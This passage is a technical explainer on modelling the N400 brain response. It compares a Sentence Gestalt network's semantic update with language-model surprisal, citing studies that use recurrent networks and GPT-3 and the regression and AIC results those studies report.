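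### How the update differs from surprisal

Surprisal is a simpler measure that also predicts the N400. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

In the artificial world, "chess" after "The man plays" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, and "Monopoly" has 1.74 bits. Surprisal can be calculated from any language model that assigns probabilities to words, however it represents sentences internally.

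Surprisal and changes in meaning can be closely related. Before the last word of "The man plays Monopoly", a listener should give the Monopoly event a probability of 0.3, and afterwards a probability of 1. Relative entropy, a standard measure of the change between two sets of probabilities, is then 1 × log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits, the same as the word's surprisal.

The two come apart when different words have the same meaning. Suppose people used two names for chess equally often. Each name would have a probability of 0.35 and a surprisal of 1.51 bits, but either would change the probabilities of the events by only 0.51 bits. An account based on meaning predicts that the N400 should follow the smaller figure. (The semantic update is not itself measured in bits, because it adds up changes in activation.)

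Rabovsky and colleagues compared the semantic update with surprisal by training a network like Elman's to predict the next word in sentences about their artificial world. Unlike the semantic update, this network's surprisal was high for reversal anomalies, at least as high as for unrelated verbs. Surprisal also rose when the words were in the wrong order, a change that does not affect the N400 in people.

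A similar network trained on 23 million sentences from the web also gave high surprisal for the reversal anomalies in the original experiment. However, its surprisal was not reliably higher for unrelated verbs than for normal ones, so it did not reproduce the basic N400 effect on these sentences either. Its failure on the reversals is therefore weak evidence that surprisal from a better language model would also fail.

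### Predicting the N400 during ordinary reading

The artificial world had too few words for the model to read the sentences used in real experiments, so these comparisons could only test whether effects went in the same direction. In *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024) removed this limitation by training a larger version of the model on about 8 million tokens of natural English. Automatic tools had labelled the events in each sentence and the roles in each event, with up to 26 types of role. The gestalt had 1,200 units, and the output represented each filler by 300 on-or-off features derived from an existing set of word vectors.

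For comparison, the researchers trained a language model with the same kind of recurrent layer to predict the next word in the same text. They also report a comparison with GPT-2, but treat it as secondary because GPT-2 is much larger and learned from far more text.

The brain recordings came from an earlier study, in which 24 people read 205 sentences (1,931 words) from little-known novels, one word at a time. Nobody had designed the sentences to produce a large or small N400. Lopopolo and Rabovsky gave the same sentences to both networks and calculated an update and a surprisal value for each word. For the update, they used the average change per unit instead of the sum, which doesn't affect the comparison because every word's sum is divided by the same number of units, 1,200.

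They then fitted regression models that predicted the voltage for each person and word from the update, from surprisal, or from both. The models also accounted for the voltage just before the word appeared and for differences between people and between words. In the table, t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Coefficient when used alone | Coefficient when used together | Improvement in AIC when added to the other |
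|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic update | 0.21 (t = 6.36) | 0.21 (t = 6.11) | 23 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 (t = 2.79) | 0.16 (t = 2.96) | 6 |

AIC compares statistical models by how closely they fit the data, with a penalty of 2 for each extra predictor. Adding the update to a model with surprisal improved the fit by 24.7 on the AIC scale, or about 23 after the penalty. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 4 is substantial. Each measure therefore predicts something the other doesn't, and the update adds more than surprisal does. The coefficients hardly change when both measures are in the model because the two are only weakly correlated, at 0.16. These figures don't show how much of the variation in the N400 either measure explains.

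The word vectors in the training targets came from a much larger body of text, which could have given the Sentence Gestalt model an unfair advantage. Lopopolo and Rabovsky also trained a version that had to name each filler instead of giving its features. With this version, the update's coefficient rose to 0.27, and adding the update to surprisal improved AIC by 39.

Lopopolo and Rabovsky also measured how much each word changed the language model's recurrent layer. This update predicted the N400 when combined with surprisal, but not when combined with the semantic update. In that case its coefficient fell to 0.04 (t = 0.99), while the semantic update's remained at 0.20. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because it suggests that the match with the N400 depends on training the network to answer questions about roles, and that change in a recurrent layer is not enough by itself.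 They note that the result needs replication.

They deliberately did not control for word frequency or position in the sentence, since both affect the N400 and they argue that a correct theory should explain these effects. But this makes the result harder to interpret. Rare words might change the gestalt more and also produce a larger N400 for some unrelated reason, and this would still count in favour of the update.

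The timing of the two effects was less clear. Across the whole group, the midpoint of the effect came at 392 milliseconds for surprisal and 492 for the update, which would fit a process that deals with words first and sentence meaning later. Midpoints calculated separately for each person averaged 373 and 397 milliseconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Surprisal from a larger language model

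Surprisal predicts the N400 better when it comes from a stronger language model. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They recorded the N400 from 50 people reading sentences built from 125 openings, each with four possible endings. For "It's hard to admit when one is...", the endings were "wrong" (the most expected word), "incorrect" (unexpected but related to "wrong"), "lonely" (equally unexpected but unrelated), and "screened" (implausible).

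A word's surprisal under GPT-3 predicted the N400 better than people's plausibility ratings, the proportion of people who completed the sentence with that word, or the similarity between the word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words. Adding plausibility or this similarity to a regression that already included surprisal did not improve the regression. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that prediction alone may explain effects that researchers had attributed to plausibility and similarity of meaning.

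The words related to the expected ending fit this conclusion least well. "Incorrect" and words like it produced an N400 almost as small as the expected words, although only about 2 per cent of people had chosen them, against 50 per cent for the expected words. GPT-3's surprisal did not fully account for how small this N400 was. Adding the similarity between each word and the expected ending seemed to help slightly, but the improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The semantic update should be small for such words, since "wrong" and "incorrect" describe nearly the same situation.

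Michaelov and colleagues compared surprisal with the similarity of word vectors, not with the semantic update, so their results do not contradict Lopopolo and Rabovsky's. They controlled for word frequency throughout. The two studies leave open whether the update would still add anything to surprisal from a model as strong as GPT-3. Reversal anomalies would be a good test. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the evidence against surprisal on those sentences came from recurrent networks, which predict the N400 less well than transformers do.

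GPT-3 may need to represent a sentence's meaning to predict the next word well, so even if surprisal predicted the N400 perfectly, that would not show that the brain only predicts words.

### Different codes with the same updates

The semantic update reduces a change in 100 or 1,200 activations to one number, which discards most of the information about the code. For example, reversing a gestalt unit turns a change from 0.2 to 0.9 into one from 0.8 to 0.1, which is still a change of 0.7. The 2^100 codes that give identical answers to every query therefore also produce identical updates for every word, so no N400 recording could distinguish between them.

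Other codes can hold the same information but have different updates. In the earlier two-unit example, units a and b stood for a male agent and for food, while c and d were mixtures of the two. Suppose the first event is the busdriver eating steak. Changing this to the busdriver kissing the teacher gives an update of 1 in both codes, but changing it to the teacher kissing the busdriver gives an update of 2 with a and b and only 1 with c and d. For the second change, a recording could help decide between the codes, but only if the brain's response adds up changes the way the formula does. The N400 is also a sum, since electrodes on the scalp detect activity only when something like ten million neurons are active together.

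Networks with very different codes can reproduce N400 effects too. In *A Model of Online Temporal-Spatial Integration for Immediacy and Overrule*, Uchida, Lair and colleagues (2021) used word vectors learned from Wikipedia and trained a recurrent network to output the average vector of the words so far. They predicted the N400 from how much the next word's vector differed in direction from this output. The model simulated a well-known experiment in which "The peanut was salted" produces a larger N400 than "The peanut was in love" after people read a story about a singing, dancing peanut. An average ignores word order, so the network's target output does not record who did what to whom.

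Lopopolo and Rabovsky accept that a correlation with the N400 cannot prove that the brain uses the same mechanism as the model. Their results are evidence of when a reader's representation changes and by how much, but a large update at "dog" does not show that any part of the pattern stands for a dog. Methods that compare whole patterns, such as Laakso and Cottrell's, preserve more information about how content is encoded, but they need recordings more detailed than one voltage per word.

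Rabovsky and colleagues suggest an experiment that would connect the size of the response to its content. People sometimes misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as saying that the dog did the biting. If the N400 reflects a change in the represented event, it should be small at "man" when the reader makes this mistake, because the expected event has not changed. When the reader understands the sentence correctly, the N400 should be large, or a later brain response should show that the reader has revised the first interpretation. Asking a question after each sentence would show which event the reader had in mind.
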